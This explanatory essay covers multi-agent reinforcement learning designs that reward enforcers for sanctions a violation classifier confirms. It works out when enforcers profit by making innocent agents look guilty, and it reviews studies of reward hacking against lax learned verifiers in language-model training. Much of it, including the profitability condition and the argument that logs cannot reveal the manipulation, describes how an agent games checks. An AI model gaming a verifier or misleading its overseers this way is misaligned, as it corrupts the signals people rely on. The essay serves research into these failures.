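# How agents paid to punish violators can fool the classifier that identifies them

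## Sanctions, norms and the classifier that decides who is guilty

In some computer systems, several learning programs, called agents, share an environment and can punish one another for breaking its norms. In a few published designs, an agent earns a reward for punishing another only if a classifier (a model trained to sort conduct into permitted and forbidden) labels the punished agent a violator. An agent can therefore earn the reward by finding violators or by making innocent agents look like violators to the classifier.

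In one example, eight agents share an orchard where fruit grows only if somebody plants. Planting takes time, and every agent would rather eat. Each agent can fire a beam that freezes whoever it hits. The shooter scores one point if a classifier judges, from a picture taken just before the shot, that the frozen agent was free-riding, meaning that it ate without planting. An agent can earn the point by searching the orchard for free-riders. It can earn the same point by following a hard-working planter and firing when the planter stops to eat, because the picture then shows an agent with fruit and no seedling.

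The *enforcer* is the agent that can punish and that earns reward for some of its punishments. The *target* is the agent it punishes or considers punishing. The enforcer receives a point, called the *verified-sanction reward*, for a punishment only when the *violation classifier* labels the target a violator.

### Agents that learn side by side

The agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. As Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, explain it, each agent has a policy, a mapping from what it observes to what it does, and a neural network stores that policy. Training adjusts the network so that the agent collects more reward. The usual quantity to maximise is the expected value of

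r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A point for freezing a free-rider and a point for freezing a planter enter this sum as the same number.

With several agents, the setting becomes a partially observed Markov game. At each step, each agent receives its own partial view of the environment's state, and all of them act at once. The state then changes, partly by chance, and each agent collects its own reward. An orchard agent might see only the trees and neighbours within a few paces, so it seldom knows what a neighbour did a minute ago. Designers can make up for this by leaving visible traces of past actions. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) uses two games in which an agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted or the pollution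 it last cleaned. Eating can turn it grey, so a grey agent is typically a free-rider.

The agents also learn in a decentralised way. Each trains its own network on its own experience, without access to another's rewards or policy. All of them can read a record of who had the chance to punish whom, in what circumstances, and whether they did. This restriction has practical grounds, since a company may not want to publish its self-driving car's reward function and a human driver could not publish one at all, but the car and the driver can both punish others by honking.

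Agents that maximise their own rewards often end up in a social dilemma, where the choice that is best for each agent leaves all of them worse off. The standard example is the public goods game. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with five players who each hold one unit and may put it into a pool. The game triples the pool and divides it equally among the players. A player who contributes gets back only 0.6 of their own unit, a loss of 0.4 whatever the others do, so a selfish player keeps it. Yet each player ends with 3 if all five contribute, compared with 1 if all five keep their units.

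A *sanction* is an action that all agents recognise as punishment, such as a freezing beam, a fine or removal from the game. *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contrasts sanctions with regimentation, which makes the forbidden act impossible, as closing a road does. In the paper's own setting, no authority can do either, so the compliant agents have to act together against the defectors. A recognised sanction can also serve other ends. In the games of Vinitsky and colleagues, an agent may zap a neighbour to reach the berries first, so zapping an innocent neighbour can benefit the shooter even without a reward for punishing.

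The violation classifier takes an observation or record of conduct and outputs whether the conduct breaks a norm. Its true positive rate is the share of real violations that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. The proportion of flagged agents who are guilty also depends on how common violators are. Suppose that 10 agents in 100 free-ride, and that the classifier flags 90% of the free-riders and 10% of the workers. It then flags nine free-riders and nine workers. Balanced accuracy, the measure that Vinitsky and colleagues report, averages the accuracy on guilty and on innocent cases, and would be 90% here. Yet an enforcer that fired at every flagged agent would hit a worker half the time, and would earn a point for each worker it hit.

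### Why a designer would pay only for verified sanctions

An agent that punishes another spends time aiming, sometimes pays a fee and may provoke retaliation, while everyone benefits from the better behaviour that follows. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) calls this a second-order free-rider problem, because each agent does best when others punish and it doesn't. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) gives language-model agents the same dilemma in a game where a player can give up one token to make another player lose three.

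People will punish voluntarily to some extent. *Punishment* (Raihani and Bshary, 2019) reviews laboratory games in which participants pay to punish strangers they will never meet again, though studies outside the laboratory suggest that people are often unwilling to punish. The review also finds that people frequently punish cooperators, and proposes that much punishment is competitive. If punishing reduces the target's payoff by more than the punisher's, the punisher gains relative to the target, whether or not the target did anything wrong. An agent that learns only from its own reward has no built-in motive to enforce justice, so a designer who wants it to punish free-riders will probably have to reward it for doing so.

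If an agent is paid for every punishment and the payment exceeds the cost of a shot, it profits by firing at everyone in range. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, measured a milder version of this in people. One player could keep $20 or split it equally with a second player, and a third could then take money from the first. In a repeated game with 668 participants, third players who received five cents per punishment punished players who had kept everything in 72% of cases, compared with 51% for unpaid punishers. Payment also nearly tripled the punishment of players who had shared fairly, from 8% to 23%.

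Participants also shared less when punishers were paid, even in the first round, before anyone had experienced how the punishers behaved. Alam and Rai conclude that payment makes it less clear what a punishment communicates. In a further experiment with 1,011 participants, they told some players that the punisher could act only against those who kept all the money. Sharing rose, and it rose more where punishers were paid. That restriction is the nearest human counterpart to a verified-sanction reward with a perfect verifier, although it made wrongful punishment impossible, whereas the reward only removes the incentive for it.

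*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) simulates a perfect verifier. In its berry-gathering game, an agent that shoots another loses 20 points, and the target loses 35. An agent that eats a forbidden berry appears in a different colour to the others, and hitting an agent with this mark earns the shooter 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Hitting an unmarked agent earns nothing, so the shooter loses 20. If the target is marked with probability p, the expected gain is 35p − 20, which is positive only when p exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. Köster and colleagues point out that the losses from mistaken punishment counteract indiscriminate punishing.

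But in their game, the environment applied the mark directly, based on which berry the agent ate. If a violation classifier applies the mark instead, p becomes the probability that the classifier flags the target. An enforcer may be able to raise that probability without changing what the target has done.

Tang and colleagues reject rewarding agents for punishing, which they call unrealistic, and in their own method every sanction reduces the punisher's reward. One of the methods they compared it with is labelled the Classifier Norm Model (CNM), the name of a 2021 agent design by Vinitsky and colleagues that learns a norm classifier from public sanctions and rewards sanctions that agree with it. In a two-player coin-collecting game, both CNM agents ended up punishing every action, optimising only the reward for sanctions, and never learned to collect coins. This result is hard to interpret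 because the citation attached to the baseline leads to a different paper, by Yaman and colleagues, so the implementation may not match the 2021 design. Tang and colleagues also report only over-punishment and do not show that either agent fooled a classifier.

### Three standards of innocence

The designer's rule, the group's actual pattern of disapproval and the classifier's output can differ on whether a target is innocent.

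The designer's rule is whatever the designer wrote down or programmed. In the berry game, it is a list of forbidden berries. In one condition the list includes a harmless berry, so guilt under the rule does not imply harm. The group may ignore the official rule. *Normative Modules*, a 2024 paper on agents that observe and converse in natural language, placed an agent beside an institution whose classifications the community did not follow. With one neighbour, the agent obeyed the institution, but it learned to disobey as the population grew.

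A group can also settle on a norm that no designer would have chosen. In Vinitsky and colleagues' planting game, half the agents prefer red berries, half prefer green and none prefers blue, yet some populations ended up planting mostly blue. If neighbours punish departures from blue, the group treats an agent that plants red as guilty, even though the agent has broken no rule meant to serve the group's preferences.

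All three standards differ in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which studied agents that could see one another's graded work. An automated check accepted solutions that cheated by exploiting a faulty test, and agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat again on a new problem. The paper concludes that the check "provided the group norm". But most agents also copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected, so the group's conduct did not depend only on the check's output.

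Whether an enforcer has fooled the classifier depends on the standard used to judge guilt. Vinitsky and colleagues hold that conduct in their simulation has no "objective normative status", and that an act is a transgression if the group has punished similar acts in the past. If one accepts this and lets the classifier stand for the group, the classifier cannot be wrong, and an enforcer that manipulates it into flagging a planter has by definition caught a violator. Calling that planter innocent requires a *reference standard*, a rule or judgement separate from the classifier that determines whether a target is guilty. A *false positive* is a case that the classifier labels a violation but that is not one under the reference standard.

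In a simulation, the natural standard for judging guilt is the log of actions, which shows whether the target planted anything recently. A researcher who prefers the group's own norm could measure what agents disapprove of in a population where no agent is rewarded for verified sanctions. Counting the tested population's current sanctions would be circular, because they include the enforcer's own shots, which may also shift the norm. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that sanctions work largely by signalling to onlookers what is normative. A wrongful sanction that nobody contests could presumably send the same signal.

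The standard must also judge agents by their conduct rather than their appearance. The CNM classifier works from a single frame, and Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on a visual cue that correlates with the behaviour. A planter might eat one berry and turn grey in a group that has always zapped grey agents. It would be guilty if judged by its picture but innocent if judged by what it did over the last hundred steps, and an enforcer has something to exploit only if the standard is conduct.

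The reference standard used to identify false reports can also be wrong. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) study false reports by language-model agents. They use a separate language model to judge whether each agent's recent actions broke the written norms. A more expensive judge agreed with it on 81–89% of agents, and when the cheaper judge erred, it tended to miss violations. Some of the reports counted as false may therefore have been true.

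### Error, evasion and manipulation

An enforcer can sanction an innocent target without having manipulated the classifier, which may have misread an unusual scene. Agents can also pick the wrong target when there is no classifier and no payment for punishing. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), some language models playing a public goods game spent their own points on punishing the highest contributors. They did this from the first round, when there was nothing yet to retaliate for. One larger model leaned towards punishing low contributors instead.

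A false flag counts as manipulation by the enforcer only if the enforcer's own behaviour made the flag more likely and the enforcer keeps behaving this way because such flags bring reward. The enforcer doesn't need a concept of deceit, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour tends to precede reward. An agent that happens to earn more when it views planters from angles at which they look idle will come to favour those angles. The enforcer therefore influences which scenes the classifier receives, so a false positive rate measured on everyday scenes is a poor guide to how often the classifier will flag innocent targets.

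One could test for manipulation by training a second population that is rewarded according to the reference standard instead of the classifier, then comparing how often the classifier flags innocent targets in the scenes that each population's enforcers produce. Ordinary error should appear in both, so a higher rate in the population rewarded by the classifier would suggest manipulation.

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) gives a theoretical account of evasion by violators, in which training penalizes an agent only when scoring registers a violation. An agent that breaks the norm only where nothing registers it therefore incurs no penalty, just like an agent that never breaks it. Evasion lowers the classifier's true positive rate, whereas manipulation by the enforcer raises its false positive rate. A remedy for one can worsen the other. If the designer lowers the score at which the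 classifier flags a case, the classifier will miss fewer evaders, but the enforcer will need less effort to get an innocent target flagged.

Literature searches up to October 2026 found no experiment that trains agents on a verified-sanction reward and measures deliberate manipulation of the classifier. Related experiments have studied paid punishment among people, classifiers that learn norms from sanctions, and the false reports that Ye and Steinhardt observed. The false reports are the closest case, but in the simplest version of Ye and Steinhardt's mechanism any report removed its target, so there was no classifier to fool, and the accuser gained by losing a competitor. The published reward formulas can be used to derive when fooling a classifier would increase an agent's reward, but whether agents would discover how to do it in training is still conjecture.

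## How a norm classifier is learned and how it pays for sanctions

### A classifier written by hand

An enforcer has to learn whom to punish and how to chase and hit them. In their 2020 berry game, Köster and colleagues simplified the choice of whom to punish by writing the classifier themselves, as a function R that assigns 1 to every berry type an agent may eat and 0 to every forbidden type. When an agent eats a forbidden berry, the environment gives it a mark that it cannot see. The mark disappears once another agent punishes the marked agent, so each mark can lead to only one reward.

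Each hit on a marked agent lowers the group's total by 20 points, because the target loses more than the shooter gains. A hit on an unmarked agent lowers it by 55. Even correct punishment leaves the group worse off unless it improves how agents behave afterwards.

In the 2022 journal version, Koster and colleagues tested whether it does. The game has 24 types of berry, one of them poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, the berries it eats start earning it one point instead of four. Agents in populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison, because too much happened between eating the berry and feeling the effect.

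With a taboo on the poisonous berry, the agents first learned to stop shooting unmarked neighbours, then hit marked ones more and more often. Once eating the forbidden berry reliably led to punishment, they ate it less, and the number of punishments fell. After this early learning, the group's total reward was higher than without a taboo, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment.

Adding a taboo on a harmless berry raised the total further for part of the training. Koster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found that this advantage was statistically significant in the fourth, fifth and sixth. In the fourth and fifth, it remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They argue that the extra violations give enforcers more practice, and that chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate. Populations that punished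 more early in training spent less time poisoned later. The correlation was −0.79 with one taboo and −0.39 with two, and the latter was not significant across 15 populations.

Another test placed a single agent in an empty room with one marked agent. Agents trained with two taboos fired at the marked agent sooner than agents trained with one. They had seen nobody eat, so they were responding to the mark alone. They would presumably have fired just as quickly at an innocent agent that carried the mark, but the environment never marked one.

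Köster and colleagues report that a few populations with a single taboo learned to shoot only marked agents but later went back to shooting innocent, unmarked ones in large numbers, even though every such shot lost 20 points. No population with two taboos relapsed. The researchers note that such instabilities are common in deep reinforcement learning, so a burst of wrongful sanctions is weak evidence that enforcers have found a profitable trick.

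Koster and colleagues compare their arrangement to medieval Iceland, where a "law speaker" declared what was unlawful and private citizens enforced it. They state that both the classification and the "hefty reward" for punishing came from outside the agents. An enforcer in this game can decide whom to shoot but cannot influence R.

### A classifier learned from public sanctions

The CNM replaces R with a neural network that each agent trains for itself. Vinitsky and colleagues define a *sanctioning opportunity* for agent i as any time another agent j is within range of i's beam. If i fires at j on the next step, they count this as disapproval. They count anything else i does as approval, whatever the reason, so an agent that is busy eating counts as approving of everyone within range. In their driving analogy, a driver who is not honking approves of the nearby cars.

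After each step, all agents receive a list of entries of the form

(i, j, c, z)

where i is the possible enforcer, j is the possible target and c is the context in which i made its choice. The last item, z, is 1 if i sanctioned j and 0 if it did not. The context could in principle include everything that i had seen and done so far. Vinitsky and colleagues use only i's current view, because the games leave visible traces of what agents did recently. They compare this to meeting a child with chocolate all over its face, where nobody needs to have seen the theft of the cookie.

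The view is an 88×88-pixel colour image covering nine cells ahead of the agent, one behind and five to each side. It does not label which visible agent is the target, so the classifier's output, strictly speaking, describes a scene rather than an individual. The beam reaches only three cells, so targets tend to appear in the same part of the image, but the classifier has to learn this from the data.

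The classifier, written Ψ, takes the context c and outputs the probability that an agent in that position would sanction. Training adjusts the network to reduce the binary cross-entropy loss over the M entries in the record:

L = −(1/M) Σ [ z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c)) ]

Only one of the two terms is active for each entry. Suppose the classifier outputs 0.9. If a sanction followed, the entry adds about 0.11 to the sum. If none followed, it adds about 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive. When the same scene occurs many times, the loss is lowest if the output equals the fraction of those occasions on which somebody fired. (In practice, training gives the rare sanctions as much total weight as the far more common non-sanctions, so the output can pass 0.5 for scenes in which most agents would hold their fire.)

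A shot at a free-rider and a shot at a rival standing near a ripe berry are both recorded as z = 1, and the loss has no term for planting, eating or harm. The classifier learns which scenes tend to precede a shot, and this matches a norm against free-riding only if agents shoot mostly at free-riders.

### How the verdict becomes a reward

Each agent adds a *pseudoreward*, an internal payment on top of what it earns in the game. Its size depends on the agent's action and the classifier's output:

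- +α if the agent sanctions and Ψ is at least 0.5
- −β if the agent sanctions and Ψ is below 0.5
- 0 if the agent does not sanction

Agents are not penalised for ignoring a violator or rewarded for sparing an innocent neighbour. Like the 20-point deduction for a shot in the berry game, the penalty β can turn a wrongful sanction into a loss. But in both designs, a sanction counts as wrongful when the mark or the classifier did not identify the target as guilty.

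The classifier reads only the frame immediately before the sanction. That frame is the enforcer's own view, which the enforcer can change by moving or turning.

The agent also receives the classifier's verdict before it acts. Vinitsky and colleagues convert the classifier's output to 1 or 0 and pass it to the policy network with the current image. An enforcer can therefore learn to fire when this input is 1 and hold fire when it is 0, without learning anything about what violators do. The architecture makes this possible, but the experiments do not show how much the trained agents relied on the input.

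Vinitsky and colleagues use a "stop-gradient" operation to keep the policy's reward training from changing the classifier's weights, so an agent cannot earn more reward by adjusting its classifier to approve more shots. Its behaviour can still affect the classifier's verdicts by influencing which frames the classifier receives and, while the classifier is still learning, which sanctions enter the public record.

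Each agent's reward comes from its own copy of the classifier. The copies learn from the same record and should mostly agree, but no other agent checks a classification before it produces a reward. The CNM differs in this way from a system in which one central classifier reviews everyone's sanctions.

Suppose a CNM agent in a planting game sees a grey agent two cells ahead and its classifier outputs 0.8. The policy receives a 1 and the agent fires. It earns α, the grey agent freezes, and the record gains an entry with z = 1. If a second agent also had the grey agent in range but kept eating, the record gains another entry with z = 0, based on the second agent's view. If the classifier had output 0.2, the shooter would have lost β for the same shot, but the record would still have gained an entry with z = 1.

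### Two games in which colour shows recent conduct

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the design in two games. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share 384 berry sites, which they can replant in red, green or blue. Each colour grows faster as its share of the sites increases, so everyone would benefit from agreeing on a single colour. Each agent favours either red or green, and earns 2 points for a berry of that colour and 1 for any other. In Clean Up with Startup Problem, agents eat apples, which grow well only if the group concentrates on removing one of two types of pollution.

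The main runs set β to twice α, but the amounts differed between the games:

| | Allelopathic Harvest | Clean Up with Startup Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Independent training runs | 20 | 10 |
| Reward for food | 1 or 2 per berry | 1 per apple |
| α, for a sanction the classifier supports | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| β, for a sanction it does not support | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Steps before the classifier stops learning | 100 million | 50 million |

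These values come from the appendix. According to the main text, the classifier stops learning at 50 million steps in Allelopathic Harvest. The researchers stopped its training because populations improved early and then declined when it kept learning.

The pseudoreward for a supported sanction is a fifth of the reward for an ordinary berry in Allelopathic Harvest and equal to the reward for an apple in Clean Up. In both games, the first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. The mark fades if nobody hits the target again within 50 steps. A second hit before then removes the target for 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score.

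The colours that distinguish workers from free-riders do not exactly match how agents behave. In Clean Up, an agent can eat 20 apples in a row without cleaning and keep a worker's colour, turning grey only on the 21st.

In Allelopathic Harvest, agents initially mistook honest planters for free-riders when nearly all the sites had the same colour, because the planters had little left to replant and turned grey as they ate. Vinitsky and colleagues saw agents respond by rapidly recolouring berries to avoid being misidentified. The researchers then changed the game so that an agent that eats a berry turns grey with probability 1 − m, where m is the share of sites with the most common colour. At m = 0.8, that probability is 0.2.

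The paper mentions this episode only briefly and gives no figures, but the episode is direct evidence that learning agents will act to control how guilty they look. These agents did so to protect themselves, whereas an enforcer that made a neighbour look guilty would exploit the same mismatch between an agent's colour and its conduct for a different purpose.

### What the trained populations did

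The classifier quickly learned to predict sanctions with high balanced accuracy. Vinitsky and colleagues used 0.9 as a guide for when to stop training it, and its accuracy remained fairly high afterwards. Because it succeeded with single frames, they infer that the early norm was simple, such as zapping agents of a certain colour or zapping anyone who might compete for a visible berry. In the second case, the classifier would have learned to label attacks on competitors for food as approved.

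Accuracy converged faster when the pseudoreward was on, because agents adjusted their shooting to match the classifier. High accuracy therefore shows that the classifier and the agents agree, but both could be wrong about who had been free-riding. Vinitsky and colleagues did not compare the classifier's labels with a log of what each target had done, so their accuracy figures do not give a false positive rate based on actual behavior.

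The groups nevertheless did better with the CNM than without it. In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common colour came to occupy more than half of the sites on average, and the agents' combined return rose. In Clean Up, the groups concentrated on one type of pollution and collected more apples. The returns include the losses that sanctions impose on targets but exclude the pseudoreward, which Vinitsky and colleagues treat as an internal drive, so the improvement does not come from agents being rewarded for shooting.

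It did not come from less shooting either, since agents zapped about as often as in the baseline in Allelopathic Harvest and more often in Clean Up. Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that the agents must have changed how they used sanctions. In Allelopathic Harvest, they compared an agent's risk of being zapped in each colour. Agents that were grey or had the second most common colour faced a higher risk than those in the dominant colour, and the CNM widened this difference. This gave each agent a stronger reason to plant what the others planted, although the comparison again sorts targets by appearance.

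The same process could stabilise a poor choice, such as the mostly blue orchards that no agent preferred. The CNM amplifies weak patterns in the agents' early, mostly random behaviour. If they happen to plant more blue berries and punish free-riders, the classifier learns to classify planting blue as approved, and agents then earn the pseudoreward for punishing those who don't. Most planting patterns changed little after the first 100 million steps, although there was some drift and one population returned to complete free-riding. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in other games the design might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

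They also tested variants of the design in Clean Up, with ten runs each. In one, each classifier learned only from sanctions its own agent had observed. The groups still did better than the baseline but not as well as with a public record, probably because each classifier had far fewer examples, which would make its estimate of the norm noisier. Private records might also make the agents' classifiers disagree more often, though the experiment did not measure this.

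In another variant, α and β were both 0.9, slightly less than the value of an apple. An agent could then profit from an unsupported shot if firing gained it an extra apple. Collective return fell slightly but stayed above the baseline. The benefits of the CNM therefore do not depend on the penalty being exactly twice the reward, at least in this game. The result is weaker evidence about the accuracy of individual sanctions, since a group can prosper while its members regularly shoot some innocent agents.

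### Learning norms from sanctions in 2025 and 2026

Later work still treats sanctions as a way for agents to learn norms but often drops the reward for enforcing them. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) treats a sanction as information, which can influence people who only hear about it through gossip. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) restates the definition, describing a sanction as socially caused information that makes an action less likely than an alternative when it had been more likely. If an agent would probably have eaten, and a neighbour's remark makes it more likely to plant than to eat, the remark is a sanction against eating, even if the neighbour gets no reward for making it.

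In Ye and Steinhardt's experiments, language-model agents can report violators. The prompt makes reporting optional, presents it as a responsibility, and offers no reward for it.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar norm by joining a community that already follows it. The newcomer enters a simulated café, bank or similar place with 5 to 9 other agents, whose movements are controlled by a scripted planner. One of 50 arbitrary norms applies, such as leaving by the left door or moving only on even-numbered turns. When any agent breaks the norm, the environment immediately marks that agent with a red cross that everyone can see.

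The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm. It can move or wait, but it cannot punish anyone. Its reward is its task reward minus a penalty for each sanction it receives, so it earns nothing from enforcement. The sanctions are always correct because the environment calculates them from the hidden norm, much as it applied the mark in the berry game.

Even with perfect sanctions, current language models often fail to infer the norm. Claude Opus 5, the best of those tested, completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of episodes on familiar layouts. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%, and in 90.7% when Li and colleagues gave it the norm. Most of its failures therefore came from not inferring the norm rather than from being unable to follow it.

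The models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and almost nothing from watching unsanctioned agents. But a CNM classifier trains on all these events, including every decision not to fire. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a rule that agents must not move within six cells of a member of another group. It then saw 173 such moves go unpunished and dropped the rule only after being sanctioned for one of its own moves. An enforcer using that rule would have counted all 173 moves as violations.

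Li and colleagues also trained a smaller model to judge whether another agent's proposed action would break the norm, as a violation classifier does. Training improved its performance on the task itself, but when the model entered communities with new norms, its rate of completing the task without a violation stayed at zero. Training it both to judge others and to choose permitted actions raised the rate to 13.7%. These scores measure how well the model obeyed the norms, not how often it would have accused an innocent agent.

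## When punishing the innocent pays

An enforcer that punishes every target the classifier flags earns α each time, whether or not the target is guilty. Even if the enforcer manipulates nothing, some of this income comes from the classifier's ordinary mistakes, and how much depends on how common violations are.

Suppose that a classifier flags 90% of violations and 2% of innocent conduct, and that enforcers fire at every flagged target. Over 10,000 encounters, the results would be:

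| | 5% of conduct violates | 0.5% of conduct violates |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty targets hit | 450 | 45 |
| Innocent targets hit | 190 | 199 |
| Share of targets hit who are guilty | 70% | 18% |

In the right-hand column, the norm has worked, and agents break it a tenth as often. The classifier is as accurate as before, but more than four fifths of the enforcers' income now comes from punishing targets it wrongly flagged. At these error rates, most flagged targets are innocent once violations fall below about 2.2% of conduct. If violations stopped altogether, enforcers would still earn 200α per 10,000 encounters.

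The CNM's training may make this worse because it gives sanctions and non-sanctions equal total weight. Suppose agents take 1% of all opportunities to fire, but 2% in one kind of scene. A classifier that fitted the reweighted record perfectly would output about 0.67 for that scene, so an enforcer would earn α for a shot that agents do not take 98% of the time. This follows from Vinitsky and colleagues' loss function, but they do not report how often it happened.

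### The profitability condition

An enforcer can earn more if it can cause mistakes instead of waiting for them. Let f be the probability that the classifier flags an innocent target in ordinary circumstances. Let m be the probability after the enforcer has done something to make the target look guilty, at a cost of c in lost reward. If the enforcer fires only when it sees a flag, the manipulation pays when

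α(m − f) > c

With α = 1, f = 0.02, m = 0.4 and c = 0.1, each attempt adds 0.38 to the enforcer's expected reward and costs 0.1, for a net gain of 0.28. The enforcer profits even though 60% of attempts fail. It would break even at m = 0.12.

The enforcer could spend the same time looking for real violators. In the table's example, an ordinary encounter earns 0.064 on average when 5% of conduct violates the norm, and 0.024 when 0.5% does. An attempt at manipulation earns 0.30 after costs, about as much as five ordinary encounters in the first case and twelve in the second. Violations would have to make up about 32% of conduct for an ordinary encounter to earn as much. The incentive to manipulate therefore grows as the norm succeeds and violations become rarer.

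Whether the manipulation is worthwhile also depends on α. In Allelopathic Harvest, where α is 0.2, the same manipulation would gain the enforcer 0.076 points, so it would be worthwhile only if the enforcer lost less than about a thirteenth of an ordinary berry by doing it. In Clean Up, where α is worth a whole apple, the limit would be 0.38 of an apple. An agent in either game cannot move and fire in the same step, and it could easily lose more than a thirteenth of a berry by making a short detour to set up a shot.

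### Why the penalty β gives no protection

The CNM deducts β for a sanction that the classifier does not support. If the manipulation succeeds, the classifier supports the sanction and the enforcer avoids this deduction. If it fails, the enforcer can still avoid the deduction by not firing, because the CNM policy receives the verdict before it acts. The enforcer then loses only c. Doubling β would therefore not change the enforcer's losses in either case.

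β would matter if the designer hid the verdict until after the shot and the enforcer could not predict it. With β = 2, the enforcer in the example would expect 0.4 − (2 × 0.6) − 0.1 = −0.9 per attempt, and manipulation would pay only if m exceeded 0.7. This would rule out unreliable tricks. Reliable ones would still pay, because β depends on the classifier's output and not on the target's guilt.

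The penalty may even protect the manipulator from retaliation. If a wrongly punished target fires back, its own classifier judges that shot too, and the target loses β (two apples in Clean Up) unless the classifier labels the enforcer a violator.

### Why accuracy on ordinary conduct is not a limit

A false positive rate is an average over the scenes in a particular test. Suppose the classifier flags 2% of innocent scenes, and an enforcer learns to produce only scenes like those. The classifier would then flag every innocent target in the enforcer's scenes, though its accuracy on the test would be unchanged.

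The test result does limit an enforcer that has little control over what the classifier sees. If the enforcer can make each innocent scene at most k times as common as it was in the test, m is at most k × f. With an f of 0.02, m can reach 0.4 only if k is at least 20. This limit does not apply to scenes that never occurred in the test.

An enforcer can get a similar result by waiting for the classifier to make a mistake. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of frames at random, an enforcer that followed one innocent target and fired at the first flag would have an even chance of firing within 35 frames. Successive frames look alike, so a real classifier's errors would cluster, and the wait would probably be longer for most targets.

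*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests automatic answer-checkers before anyone trains a model on them. It cautions that a false positive rate of zero in its results applies only to the generated cases. It also assumes that a learner can exploit a checker without seeing its code, using only repeated reward feedback, and an enforcer gets such feedback from every shot.

The enforcer can exploit the classifier's errors only if they follow a pattern. If they were independent of the scene, no rearrangement could raise m above f, and the enforcer could only wait for an error to occur. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of flawed checkers and concluded that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They suspect that tests on fixed data understate exploitable false positives, but note that nobody has measured this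 directly during training.

### Reward hacking

An agent engages in reward hacking when it raises the reward it is trained on, called the proxy, while doing worse on what the designer wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected rewards under the two functions.

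The function J₁ gives one point for each sanction the classifier supports, and J₂ gives one point for each sanction on a target who is guilty under the reference standard. Both deduct points for manipulation. When 5% of conduct is in violation, an enforcer that patrols honestly for 100 encounters expects 6.4 points under J₁ and 4.5 under J₂. An enforcer that uses all 100 encounters to manipulate innocent targets expects 30 under J₁ and −10 under J₂. The two functions rank these policies in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable.

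This condition is very easy to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, two reward functions fail to meet it only when they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. Nearly any classifier that makes mistakes will therefore count as hackable, including ones that no agent would exploit in practice. The researchers acknowledge that their definition is conservative. It requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, regardless of whether training would lead from one to the other.

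*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes defining reward hacking relative to a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and an agent hacks the proxy if optimising it yields less true reward than the base policy achieves. If the base policy is honest patrolling, the manipulator above counts as hacking the proxy. A classifier can meet the correlation requirement on ordinary conduct and still give the manipulator more reward than an honest patroller.

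In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study training with a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The reward depends only on the share of answers accepted, so it can rise while the share of correct answers falls. They also identify a feedback loop in which, other things being equal, training favours wrong answers more strongly when they make up a larger share of the accepted answers.

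The training record provably has the same statistical distribution whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, so a monitor that reads only the record cannot tell which they are. By the same reasoning, a log of the classifier's verdicts and the enforcers' rewards could not show whether the enforcers were catching violators or getting innocent agents classified as violators.

### What happens when models train against learned verifiers

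The closest measurements come from experiments in which language models learn from an automatic verifier's verdicts on their own answers. These experiments show that learned verifiers can fail under this kind of pressure, but not that enforcers would find the failures, because an enforcer would be exploiting verdicts about somebody else.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to answer medical and science questions, with a cheap language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. Before training, this verifier wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the science criteria, judged against a panel of three stronger models. Among criteria that the verifier newly began to credit during training, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63%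 to 75% in science. These shares cover only newly credited criteria, so they aren't directly comparable with the initial error rates. With a more accurate verifier, the share of rejected new credits stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The panel could itself be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a task with exactly computable answers. A model had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, and a program could compute which features of the request determined the decision. The researchers then rewarded the model using a laxer verifier, which checked whether the cited features were sufficient but ignored superfluous ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, and in one late example it cited eight features when only three determined the decision. Its score from the lax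 verifier ended at 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

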